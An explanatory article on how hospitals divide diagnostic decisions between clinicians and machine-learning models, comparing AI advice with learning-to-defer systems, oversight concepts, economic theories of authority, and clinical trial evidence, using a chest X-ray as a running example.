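# Who decides when clinicians and AI work together: AI advice, model-initiated deferral and accountability

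## Ways to divide a decision between a person and a model

Hospitals and clinics use machine-learning models to read medical images, screen patients for disease and suggest diagnoses. Such a model learns from past cases to produce a finding from an image or a patient record, usually with a score for how likely the finding is. Most of these models give advice on a case and a person makes the final decision, an arrangement researchers call AI-assisted decision-making. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as by far the most popular way of teaming people with models, and gives the example of a radiologist who uses computer vision when analysing a medical image.

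In learning to defer, engineers train a system to choose, case by case, between the model's decision and the person's, so that the two together perform as well as possible. The model decides some cases without any person reviewing them and hands the others to a person. The literature calls this handover deferral. Some proposals go further and use autonomous AI, whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case.

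These arrangements differ in where they place decision authority, the power to make a decision that takes effect without anyone else's approval. Knowing only that a clinician takes part tells us little about an arrangement. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), a paper on collaboration between people and models, similarly concludes from earlier work that success depends not only on whether a person takes part, but also on whether their role fits the task and the division of control.

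### One chest X-ray, four arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a woman who has been coughing for several weeks has a chest X-ray. The film shows a faint shadow, partly behind the collarbone, which could be a small tumour or nothing. The doctor who ordered the film needs a report. The answers to five questions show how a hospital has divided the decision: who sees the film, whose answer comes first, whose output takes effect, who set the rule that assigned the film, and who can still intervene.

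A clinician can work without a model. For example, the radiologist on duty opens a film that the department's rota assigned to her, notices a shadow or misses it, and writes the report. The doctor who ordered the film can question the report if it does not fit the patient.

When a model advises, it draws a box around a shadow on the film and gives a score, such as 0.62. The radiologist looks at the film, the box and the score, and may accept the box, dismiss it, or find something the model did not mark. No report leaves the department without her review. A department could also have her record her own reading before the software shows its box.

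In a system where the model either decides or defers, a component called the rejector chooses whether the model or the radiologist decides each film. If it chooses the radiologist, the film joins her list; otherwise the model's report goes out and no radiologist opens the film. The share of films that the model decides without a person is the system's coverage. A faint shadow can prompt a deferral only if the model detects it. If the model misses the shadow, it may return a confident "normal", and then no radiologist reads the film.

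If the model works alone, it reports on every film in the class the hospital has assigned to it and doesn't refer difficult ones to a radiologist. People may still audit past reports, recall one that turns out to be wrong, or switch the software off.

| Question | Clinician alone | Model advises | Model decides or defers | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the film? | The radiologist | The model and the radiologist, on every film | The model on every film; the radiologist on deferred films only | The model |
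| Whose answer comes first? | The radiologist's | Usually the model's | The rejector's choice, then one answer, from the model or the radiologist | The model's, and no other follows |
| Whose output takes effect? | The radiologist's | The radiologist's | The model's on films it keeps; the radiologist's on the rest | The model's |
| Who set the rule that assigns the film? | The department, through its rota | The department, which sends every film to a radiologist | The developer who trained the rejector and the hospital that set its threshold | The hospital that chose the class of films |
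| Who can still intervene? | A colleague or the ordering doctor | The radiologist, before the report goes out | On kept films, whoever the hospital has told to watch or audit | Whoever the hospital has told to watch or audit |

Other designs show why the questions need separate answers. Nalisnick and colleagues describe systems that combine the person's and the model's predictions by a vote or a statistical rule, as astronomers did when they merged volunteers' classifications with a neural network's to find supernovae. In these systems, the person and the model both answer every case, but the vote or rule determines the final decision.

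*Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) leaves every decision with the person but lets a learned policy choose when to show supporting information, such as a model's prediction. In two studies with 545 participants in all, each participant classified 20 items, and either the policy or the participant chose when to reveal the advice. On blurred photographs, accuracy was 80% when the policy chose and 77% when participants chose. On emails that might be fraudulent, accuracy did not differ significantly, and participants followed the advice less often when the policy showed it (85% of the time) than when they asked for it (96%). These tasks are very different from radiology, but a person using such a system still has decision authority on every case while an algorithm controls part of what she knows when she decides.

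### The reversal, and how far it goes

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) compare AI advice with learning to defer in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, a paper on how to teach people when to rely on a model. Under AI advice, the human observes each example and makes the final decision. Under learning to defer, which they call "the reverse setting", the final decision maker is "AI or Human", and the human does not observe every example because the model might not defer.

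AI advice and learning to defer differ in whether the person or the system decides whose answer to use. Mozannar and colleagues describe a person receiving advice as having two parts: a predictor, which produces her own answer, and a rejector in her head, which determines whether she gives that answer or adopts the model's. Her rejector uses her own view of the case and the model's message. In learning to defer, the rejector is part of the system, and it determines whether to refer the case to the person using only the information available to the model.

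The difference in inputs matters as much as the difference in ownership. The advised radiologist can weigh the model's box on the film against the referral letter, an older film or a conversation with the ward before deciding. A deferral system chooses whether to show her the film before she has contributed anything, and the letter can't affect that choice unless it is among the system's inputs. In the deferral methods that Mozannar and colleagues compared, whichever of the two answers does so without the other's prediction.

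A hospital can also read and change the threshold at which a deferral system hands a case to a person, but it can only try to train a radiologist's judgment about when to rely on a model. Mozannar and colleagues tried such training with online workers who answered questions about text passages with help from a simulated model that was reliable on some topics and wrong on others. After nine teaching examples, 25 of 50 participants had written down the right lesson about where to trust the model, and even they often failed to follow it when they should have relied on the model. The workers were not experts and the model's errors followed an unusually clear pattern, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists. It does illustrate the problem a hospital faces when it leaves the choice to people, since it can require them to make the final decision but cannot set the point at which they accept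 the software's advice.

The reversal is only partial, however, because the radiologist still makes the full decision on every film the model defers to her. In the standard version, she does so without seeing the model's answer, which makes her more like a clinician working alone than one advised by a model. What she loses is the decision on the films that are not deferred.

When a model decides whether to hand over a case, it follows choices that people made. People picked the cases used to train the rejector and decided how much weight to give a missed tumour, a needless follow-up scan and an hour of a radiologist's time. People also chose the rule for handing over a case, which is usually to do so when the person is more likely than the model to be right. Those who make these choices often don't work with the resulting system themselves. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026),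 a study based on interviews with 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, points out that the person using a workplace AI system may not have chosen how much autonomy it has, may not benefit from its deployment, and may not bear formal responsibility for what follows.

An institution, then, controls the rule but does not look at the woman's film. If her film goes to the model, people have chosen the policy that sent it there, but nobody has decided that this particular film should go unread.

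The two arrangements also tend to serve different purposes. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, distinguishes assisting with individual decisions from its own aim of automating part of a large volume of them. Deferral serves the second aim. Nalisnick and colleagues call it semi-automation, in which the person ideally answers only a small fraction of cases. In their example, also from moderation, a model removes plainly forbidden posts and moderators judge the ambiguous ones using context and common sense. An advisory system that sends every film to a radiologist may make her faster or more accurate, but it does not reduce the number of films she has to read.

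### What "human in the loop" leaves open

The usual term for human participation, "human in the loop", fits almost every arrangement in the table. *Conditional Delegation* notes that writers use it broadly, often for training in which a person's feedback improves the model. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) defines it as a set of oversight mechanisms that can sit at any stage from data collection to everyday use. By that definition, a radiologist who labelled training films two years ago could count as the human in the loop, even if nobody reads the woman's X-ray today.

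Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, want to reserve "human in the loop" for systems that the AI drives, such as a video recommender that takes account of users' corrections but still picks the next video. They propose "AI in the loop" for systems where the person is in control. Their example is a physician who prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury in a patient with diabetes. The system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes. She may answer that relieving acute pain matters more, or she may learn that the patient never mentioned the diabetes and change the prescription. Either way, she decides what to prescribe, and the practice would continue without the software.

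In this usage, an advisory X-ray model is AI in the loop and a deferral system is human in the loop. Natarajan and colleagues care about the label because it changes what one should measure. One can learn a good deal about a system that the model drives from the model's accuracy, but much less about a system in which a physician may ignore or misread the model. For the second kind of system, they ask for evidence on health outcomes and on what each component adds.

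They do not always specify who decides in their examples, though. They class early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as a task to automate, with a model that detects anomalies in scans, and treatment planning as a task for collaboration, with a physician who picks and adapts a plan. But a detected anomaly can go straight into the record or to a neurologist who makes the diagnosis, and in the second case the model has only advised. They also class fraud detection as automated while describing humans who confirm what the AI flags.

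Other writers use the same two terms in somewhat different senses. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) applies the distinction to software agents and adds a difference in timing, with humans involved continuously when AI is in the loop and selectively when a human is in the loop. In *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025), the terms depend on who does most of the work. A model makes the first pass through the research papers and a researcher validates every data point. This counts as human in the loop there, even though the researcher can reject anything the model extracts. If a model drafted reports and a radiologist checked and signed them, the radiologist would be "in the loop" in this sense, whereas in Natarajan and colleagues' sense the model would be.

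*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a more exact division, based on what would happen if the person did nothing rather than on who is at the centre. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and on the loop if the process produces decisions by default and the person can prevent, modify or override them. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. At one level of an older scale of automation, the computer acts only if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. On that scale, the change is one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind, because at the second level the action goes ahead if the human does nothing.

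Their test is practical because a hospital can check whether reports would still go out without the radiologist. Under AI advice they would stop, so she is in the loop, even if her only remaining task is a mandatory signature. If reports would continue because the model works alone, anyone watching it is at most on the loop.

Deferral, taken as a single process, meets neither definition, because some reports go out without the radiologist and others wait for her. Baum and Laux allow for such cases by dividing the process. In their example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its route unaided, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. If the X-ray system is divided the same way, the radiologist is in the loop for deferred films. For kept films, she is on the loop if she can stop or change a report, and otherwise she has no part in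 them.

It also matters when a person can step in. Someone who watches the model's reports as they go out can stop the one about the woman's shadow. A reviewer who reads the logs at the end of the week can only improve how the system treats later patients, unless the hospital holds the reports until the review is done. A committee that sets the deferral threshold and revisits it controls in advance what the model may decide. Baum and Laux count this as being on the loop, provided that the committee can see how the system behaves and revise the threshold. A threshold that nobody can revise is just part of the design. "A human is on the loop" can therefore describe a radiologist who can stop a report as it goes out or a committee that meets every quarter, but only the radiologist could have changed this woman's report before it took effect.

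### Formal and real authority

A gate can be a formality, as when a person must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement. Baum and Laux count this person as in the loop but not as an overseer, a distinction that matters for European law on human oversight. They add that a person's causal position does not show how independent her judgement is. A clinician who has supervised an early-warning system in intensive care for long enough may come to recognise danger by the system's criteria, which makes her worse at catching its errors. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure the effect.

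The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board they barely influence, and top executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects.

Their explanation turns on information. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects, and at first neither knows which are good. The superior learns the payoffs with probability E, at a cost g(E) that rises with her effort. The subordinate learns them with probability e and recommends the project that he likes best. If the superior is informed, she picks her own favourite, worth B to her. If she is not and he is, she accepts his proposal, which is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their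 interests agree. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term covers the case where the subordinate has real authority without formal authority, which happens with probability (1 − E)·e. The superior may overrule him at any time, but she has good reason not to, because she knows too little to choose better than he does and overruling him blindly could lead to a worse outcome.

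The superior in Aghion and Tirole's account resembles an advised radiologist, with E as the chance that she forms her own view of a film and e as the chance that the model has a usable finding. As an invented example, suppose e is 0.95. If she examines nine films in ten properly, the model has real authority over about a tenth of them. If a longer list leaves her time for only three in ten, its share rises to about two thirds. She signs every report in both cases, and by the test of who must act she is in the loop throughout. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common in a busy reading room.

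One of the two radiologists whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said of the software, "We make the final call". In the management jobs, by contrast, some systems officially only made recommendations, but everyone expected workers to follow them. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common either situation is, and the radiologist's account is evidence about formal authority more than about real authority.

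Deferral openly gives the model authority over some films. The hospital has ruled that the model's output takes effect on any film it does not pass to a clinician, so nobody can assume from a signature that a clinician read that film. Under AI advice, the same shift in authority can happen film by film, without a rule or a change in the paperwork to show it.

Part of the economic theory does not apply to software. Aghion and Tirole find two main benefits in giving a subordinate the formal right to decide: he works harder to find good projects when nobody can overrule him, and he is more willing to take the job. Neither benefit applies to a model, but the drawback they identify, the superior's loss of control, still does. A hospital that lets a model decide some films on its own therefore has to justify doing so by the accuracy of the decisions or by the time it frees for radiologists to read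 the remaining films.

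## The case for giving the clinician the final say

Two of the main professional bodies for doctors in the United States hold that AI models should advise physicians, who should make the decisions. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published its position in June 2024. The ACP wants AI tools to enhance human intelligence (*New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it*, Medical Xpress, 2024). It says that AI should "complement and not supplant the logic and decision making of physicians and other clinicians" (quoted in *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, Medical Economics, 2026).

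The American Medical Association (AMA) prefers the term "augmented intelligence", which it uses in *Artificial intelligence vs. augmented intelligence* to stress that AI should assist people. At the AMA's annual meeting in June 2026, delegates adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool and reject it as an autonomous decision-maker. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that they also asked for laws on autonomous and semi-autonomous tools for diagnosis, prescribing and similar tasks. The laws would require these tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician.

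A hospital with a deferral system might claim to meet that condition, since a physician could direct in advance that the software report certain films. The AMA's wording leaves open whether a general direction is enough or a physician has to review each case.

The AMA's position is also changing. In October 2026 it released a framework for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out clinical tasks with some independence. The framework's central principle, quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". If authority depends on evidence, the physician's final say is a default that good enough evidence could change. But the framework is voluntary, and the AMA still distinguishes between a tool and a doctor. In November its answer to *Who can be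 licensed as a physician?* was "Not AI".

### What the clinician adds

The professional bodies' statements contain several arguments, and some of them support more control for the clinician than others.

One reason to give the clinician the final say is that clinicians often know things about the patient that the model has no access to. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, wants care decisions guided by "a physician who understands their individual needs". In the X-ray example, the radiologist could phone the ward and learn that the woman had pneumonia a month ago, which can leave a shadow for weeks. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with veterinary radiologists, tested software that its developers had trained on single images. The software did not use case notes or other views of the same animal, which radiologists normally have.

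The argument is strongest for models like that one. If a hospital gives a newer language model the whole patient record, the clinician's advantage shrinks to what nobody wrote down, such as how ill the patient looks. She has even that advantage only if she finds these things out. A radiologist who reads film after film without calling anyone may have little more information about the patients than the software has.

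Patients with the same finding may also want different things. A CT scan could quickly show whether the faint shadow is a tumour, but it exposes the woman to more radiation and may reveal harmless spots that need months of follow-up. She might want the scan at once or prefer to repeat the X-ray in six weeks. Whyte made a related point in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), saying that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself practising medicine.

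This supports a physician's authority over treatment and follow-up more than over the reading of a film, because whether the woman has a tumour does not depend on what she wants. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Someone has to choose how suspicious a shadow must look before it goes into the report, and software with a single threshold treats all patients as if they weighed the risk of a missed tumour against that of a needless scan in the same way. A report of "normal" may also end the investigation before anyone has asked the patient what she wants.

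A clinician can also catch a model's mistakes. An AMA council report quoted by Henry lists opaque reasoning and "confabulations", statements that a generative model makes up, among the unsolved problems. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) describes a small example. A language model's analysis of a case included a fever, and a physician objected that the case description did not mention one. The model corrected the error in its next answer: the patient had felt feverish, but a temperature of 99.6 °F is below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F.

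Such catches improve accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Suppose a model is right on 90 films in 100 and a radiologist corrects five of its ten errors. If she also wrongly overrules it on five of the 90 films it got right, or one in eighteen, she cancels the gain. As the model improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could wrongly change. Critics of the professional bodies expect that once models are consistently better than physicians, physicians' overrides will not improve accuracy.

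The AMA also wants a person to answer for the decision. A physician can explain to a patient why she dismissed a shadow on a scan, and a medical board can take away her licence if she was careless. Software cannot be held accountable in either way, although its developer and the hospital can be made to answer for it. Patients seem to value a human check too. *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, mentions polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human conducted a final review. This polling is evidence about trust but does not show whether the review improves care.

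A signature alone does not meet the AMA's own standard of accountability. As Kallur summarises it, the October framework ties accountability to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A radiologist who signs reports without time to look at the images has very little ability to prevent harm.

The clinician also needs to be free to disagree with the software. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* (2026), the American Medical Association decided in November to seek laws that shield physicians from liability when they decline to follow a tool's recommendation. KFF reports that California has passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when using clinical AI.

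### Why having the decision may make people work harder

These arguments assume that the clinician will study the case. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in the economics paper *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider how her effort depends on who decides. Aghion and Tirole described how authority motivates whoever holds it, an effect that applies to a clinician but not to software.

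In Athey, Bryan and Gans's model, an organisation lets either a person or an AI make the decision. The AI's choices match the organisation's aims more closely, but if the AI decides, the person has less reason to learn about the options, and the organisation may lose knowledge it needs.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a hospital first gives the final say to either the model or the clinician. The clinician then chooses whether to examine the case thoroughly, which lowers her payoff by 0.3 because of the time and effort it takes. Finally, the party with the final say uses its own answer if it has one and otherwise uses the other's. If neither has an answer, nobody gains anything.

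The hospital and the clinician prefer slightly different options, perhaps because she is more cautious. Each values their own preferred option at 1 and the other's at 0.8. The model finds the hospital's preferred option in 70% of cases and nothing useful in the rest. A thorough examination reveals the clinician's preferred option in 90% of cases.

If the model has the final say, the clinician's examination matters only in the 30% of cases where the model finds nothing. Her expected gain from examining is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is less than the 0.3 she gives up by examining, so she doesn't examine and the hospital gets 0.70.

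If she has the final say and doesn't examine, she follows the model, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to her. Examining gives her a 90% chance of getting 1 instead, a gain of 0.9 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.40. That outweighs the burden of examining, so she examines. The hospital now gets 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.79. It does better by letting her decide, even though her preferences differ from its own.

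The incentive argument weakens as models improve. If the model finds the hospital's preferred option in 90% of cases, the clinician gains only about 0.25 by looking closely, so she accepts the model's answer unexamined even though the decision is hers. The hospital then gets 0.90 whoever has the final say. The argument therefore applies while the clinician's effort still adds something.

Athey, Bryan and Gans also find that an organisation that wants people to make an effort may invest less in its AI's reliability, or adopt a biased AI. In the example, if the model found an answer in only 60% of cases, examining would gain the clinician 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 even without the final say. She would examine, and the hospital would get about 0.89, more than it got by letting her decide. But a hospital would struggle to defend buying a worse model to keep its doctors attentive, and giving them the final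 say is easier to explain to patients.

The argument is theoretical, and the simplified version depends on the clinician and the hospital having different preferences. A clinician who wanted exactly what the hospital wants would gain the same from examining under either arrangement. The example also leaves out clinicians' professional pride and fear of complaints. Having the final say gives a clinician a reason to look closely, but some clinicians still accept wrong advice with little checking.

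### When the clinician sees the advice

A hospital that gives the clinician the final say still has to choose when she sees the model's advice. The software can show its output together with the film, present a full analysis before she has formed a view, as a first opinion, or withhold its output until she has recorded a provisional answer, as a second opinion. She has the same formal authority in all three workflows.

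The main reason to hold the advice back is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they encounter. A radiologist who has seen the AI's box around a shadow can't easily judge the film as she would have without it. But her own first answer may also anchor her, and reopening a case she thought she had finished takes effort.

Fogliato and colleagues compared two of these workflows with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. The model gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored 60% or more. Eleven participants saw this output together with the image. The other eight had to record a provisional answer before seeing the output, and could then revise it. The researchers picked many images on which experts had disagreed. They counted a finding as present if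 at least half of an earlier panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it.

Participants who saw the advice at once agreed with it on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for those who answered before seeing it. Most findings were plainly absent, which left little room for a difference. When the model flagged a finding, participants who saw the advice at once reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered first.

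The clearest sign of anchoring comes from findings close to the threshold. Scores of 58% and 61% mean nearly the same thing, but only the higher one produced a flag. Participants who saw the advice at once reported 20% of the findings that scored just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag seems to have influenced both groups, especially those who saw the advice at once. The difference between the groups nearly vanished for flagged findings that needed immediate care, with 67% reported in one group and 65% in the other.

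Those who answered first hardly used the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the model. They also found the advice useful on fewer images (17% against 36%), though with so few participants this could be due to chance. Recording a provisional answer did not make them measurably slower.

Both workflows had a drawback for supporters of the clinician's final say. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, when the model was wrong, participants who saw its advice at once were right 62% of the time, against 66% for those who answered first. When the model was right, the figures were 96% and 94%. These gaps are small for a study of this size, but they fit the idea that early advice influences people whether or not it is correct. Late advice left the radiologists more independent, but they then ignored a model that was more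 accurate than they were. Across all findings, the model alone scored 94% and the two groups scored 91% and 90%.

The participants had a single image and no case notes, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The experiment therefore left out some of the knowledge that is supposed to justify giving clinicians the final say. Its software is also several years old, but the finding that the radiologists were reluctant to reconsider their own answers may hold up better, since it doesn't depend on a particular model.

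### The "From tool to teammate" trial

Everett and colleagues tested the order of advice using a language model and 70 American physicians, recruited between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the physicians, 39 were still in specialist training, and nearly all worked in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Two graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing who or what had produced them.

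The software, GPT-4 with custom instructions, analysed the case, then compared its analysis with the physician's, marking where the two agreed or disagreed and criticising each diagnosis. The physician could ask it questions before submitting a final answer. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two workflows. In one, 27 physicians had the AI's analysis from the start. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then consulted the AI and kept or revised their answers.

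| Arrangement | Mean score | Cases scored |
|---|---|---|
| Physician with conventional resources | 75% | 146 |
| Physician with AI as second opinion | 82% | 146 |
| Physician with AI as first opinion | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

The paper's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which seems to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. The mean of 87% is the better figure to compare with the other three.

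No separate group worked without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who later received a second opinion. Because the rise to 82% was measured in these same physicians, some of it may come from looking at the case again. The comparison between 75% and 85% is stronger because it is between two randomly assigned groups, although physicians who knew that help was coming may have put less effort into their first answers.

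With those reservations, the results support having a model advise and a physician decide. Both workflows significantly outperformed conventional resources, and the AI helped most by reducing the number of very poor answers. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot had not significantly improved physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the gain to their design, since the model alone did about equally well in both trials. But only 8% of their participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so experience could account for part of the improvement.

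The trial does not show which order is better. The workflows differed by three points overall, which could be chance, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient, physicians who had the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher than those who received it second. In the second group, consulting the AI raised scores on these decisions in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

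The second opinion was also less independent than intended. Physicians pasted their own answers into the software together with the case, and the software was instructed to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of a physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the software had received the physician's answers, and in 3% of those where it had not. A physician who takes such agreement as confirmation may be seeing her own diagnoses repeated. A hospital could avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer.

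The result for the AI alone is the hardest to reconcile with the professional bodies' position. Physicians who could accept, reject or question the AI's analysis scored slightly lower on average than the AI did without them. The differences were not statistically significant, and with only 30 AI answers the trial could have missed a modest advantage on either side. Still, it found no sign that giving physicians the final say made the answers more accurate than the model's own. GPT-4 also predates the reasoning models released since late 2024, so a current model might well score higher on such cases.

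The trial tested whether physicians can correct a model when both have the same written information. It could not test whether physicians know things the model doesn't, or take better account of what a patient wants, because the participants never met a patient. Written cases may also favour language models, which learn from many texts of this kind. In practice, a physician must take the history, examine the patient and choose the tests, but in this trial someone had already done that.

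## The case for letting the model decide and hand over selected cases

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who could accept, reject or question a language model's analysis scored no better than the model alone. One response is to ask clinicians to decide only the cases where they are likely to do better than the model. Learning to defer is a way to find those cases. If it works, patients receive fewer wrong answers than from the model or the clinician alone, and clinicians review only a fraction of the cases.

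### Why low confidence is not enough

The simplest deferral system relies on the model's confidence. The model gives each answer a probability of being right, the hospital sets a threshold, and every film below it goes to a radiologist. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022), a review of the method's limitations, traces the idea to 1970 work on classifiers that can withhold an answer.

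In that older framework, declining carries a fixed penalty, c. If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, an answer with confidence p has an average penalty of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer whenever 1 − p is below c. When c is 0.1, it answers if it is more than 90% confident and otherwise declines.

A fixed penalty for handing over a film does not reflect how well the radiologist will read it. When the model's confidence is low, it may be wrong, but the radiologist may be no more likely to be right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on a form that lacks pigment. If the model hands over cases whenever its confidence is low, it will pass these to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the patient would have been better off with the model's uncertain answer.

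Madras and colleagues called their alternative "learning to defer". Their main change was to the quantity that training minimises. Let s be 1 if the model passes the case to a person and 0 if it answers, and let "loss" be the penalty for a wrong answer. For each training case, the older method counts

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × fixed price,

whereas learning to defer counts

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × (person's loss + fixed price).

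Passing a case to someone who gets it wrong now counts against the system, so engineers need a record of people's decisions on past cases. Madras and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, for instance if the person is never wrong. The new method is useful to the extent that people are better at some cases than others.

Their experiments used one dataset on reoffending by criminal defendants and another on patients' health. They had no suitable records of real decisions, so a second program simulated the person's decisions. On the health data, this program had each patient's main condition as an input, which the model did not, and erred on 16% of cases, compared with 21% for a model working alone. In one experiment, the researchers made the simulated person unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or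 male patients. It was then less accurate overall than the model, yet the best deferral systems outperformed both. These systems deferred more cases from the group that the simulated person judged reliably. When the simulated person was biased against a group, the system could also offset some of the bias by deferring that group's cases at a different rate.

The researchers built these patterns of error into the simulation. The experiments therefore show that training can find a person's strengths when those strengths follow a clear pattern, but they don't show whether radiologists' strengths follow one.

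### The rule for each film

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule for a system with a predictor, which gives the model's answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to defer to the clinician. They measure errors with 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the system keeps a film and the model is wrong, or defers it and the clinician is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

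The best rule follows from comparing the two options for a film. If the system keeps it, the model can do no better than give the most probable answer, and its chance of error is 1 minus the probability of that answer. If the system defers it, the chance of error is 1 minus the clinician's chance of being right on films like this one. The choice for one film doesn't affect the errors on any other, so the system makes the fewest errors overall by taking the option with the smaller chance of error each time. With x standing for everything the system knows about a film, the rule is:

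defer if P(clinician is right | x) > P(model is right | x).

If the two chances are equal, either choice gives the same expected number of errors. Mozannar and Sontag send those films to the clinician.

Suppose the model's score of 0.62 is an accurate probability that the shadow on the woman's X-ray is a tumour. If radiologists have been right on 75% of films like hers, the system should defer, because the answer "tumour" has only a 62% chance of being right. On a clearer film, the model might have a 99% chance of being right and the radiologist 97%. The system should keep that film, even though the radiologist would almost certainly read it correctly. The rule sets no minimum accuracy for either, so the system also keeps a film on which the model is right only 60% of the time if clinicians do worse.

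Nalisnick and colleagues argue that a person can outperform even the best possible prediction from x because she may know things that are not in x. Real models also fall short of the best possible prediction, for example because they were trained on too few cases of a disease. The clinician's greater knowledge of the patient is one of the main arguments for giving her the final say, and it is also an argument for deferral. It supports sending her the films on which that knowledge is likely to change the answer, although the rejector has to predict which films those are without access to that knowledge.

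Engineers can't easily train a system to minimise its number of errors, because a small adjustment to the model usually leaves that number unchanged. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more answer, alongside "tumour" and "normal". Training rewards the system for choosing the true answer, and also for choosing "defer" on films that the clinician read correctly. They prove that the ideal solution to the training problem follows the optimal rule. For the woman's film, the three outputs would be proportional to 0.62 for "tumour", 0.38 for "normal" and 0.75 for "defer". Dividing each by their sum, 1.75, gives 0.35, 0.22 and 0.43. "Defer" has the highest value, so the film goes to the radiologist.

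Training the predictor and the rejector together also lets the predictor specialise. Mozannar and Sontag describe a clinician who is always right about the larger of two patient groups and a predictor too simple to fit both. If engineers train the predictor alone, it fits neither group well, but training it with the rejector lets it leave the larger group to the clinician and learn the smaller one well. Mozannar and Sontag expect these gains to be largest when data are scarce or the predictor is limited.

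Leitão and colleagues point out that a specialised model is useless as an adviser on the films it defers, because it never learned to read them. It also can't take over those films if the radiologists are suddenly unavailable. A hospital can avoid both problems by leaving its model as it is and training only the rejector, but it then gives up the benefits of specialisation.

### A worked example

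Suppose a hospital has 1,000 films in three groups. Group A films are clear, group B films show patterns that clinicians interpret better than the model does, and group C films are ones that neither reads well.

| Group | Films | Model right | Clinician right | Clinician right with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 98% | 95% | 97% |
| B | 200 | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| C | 100 | 60% | 55% | 60% |

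Multiplying the percentages by the number of films gives the results of each arrangement:

| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers no clinician saw | Films clinicians read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 900 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Model alone | 906 | 94 | 94 | 0 |
| Model defers C | 901 | 99 | 54 | 100 |
| Model advises on every film | 915 | 85 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Model defers B and C | 921 | 79 | 14 | 300 |
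| Model defers B | 926 | 74 | 54 | 200 |

The model is least confident about group C. Deferring that group lowers the total from 906 to 901, because clinicians are even less accurate than the model on those films. Deferring group B instead raises the total to 926. If a hospital loosened the confidence rule enough to defer group B, the rule would defer group C as well. Clinicians would then read 100 more films than if only group B were deferred, and the total would be five lower.

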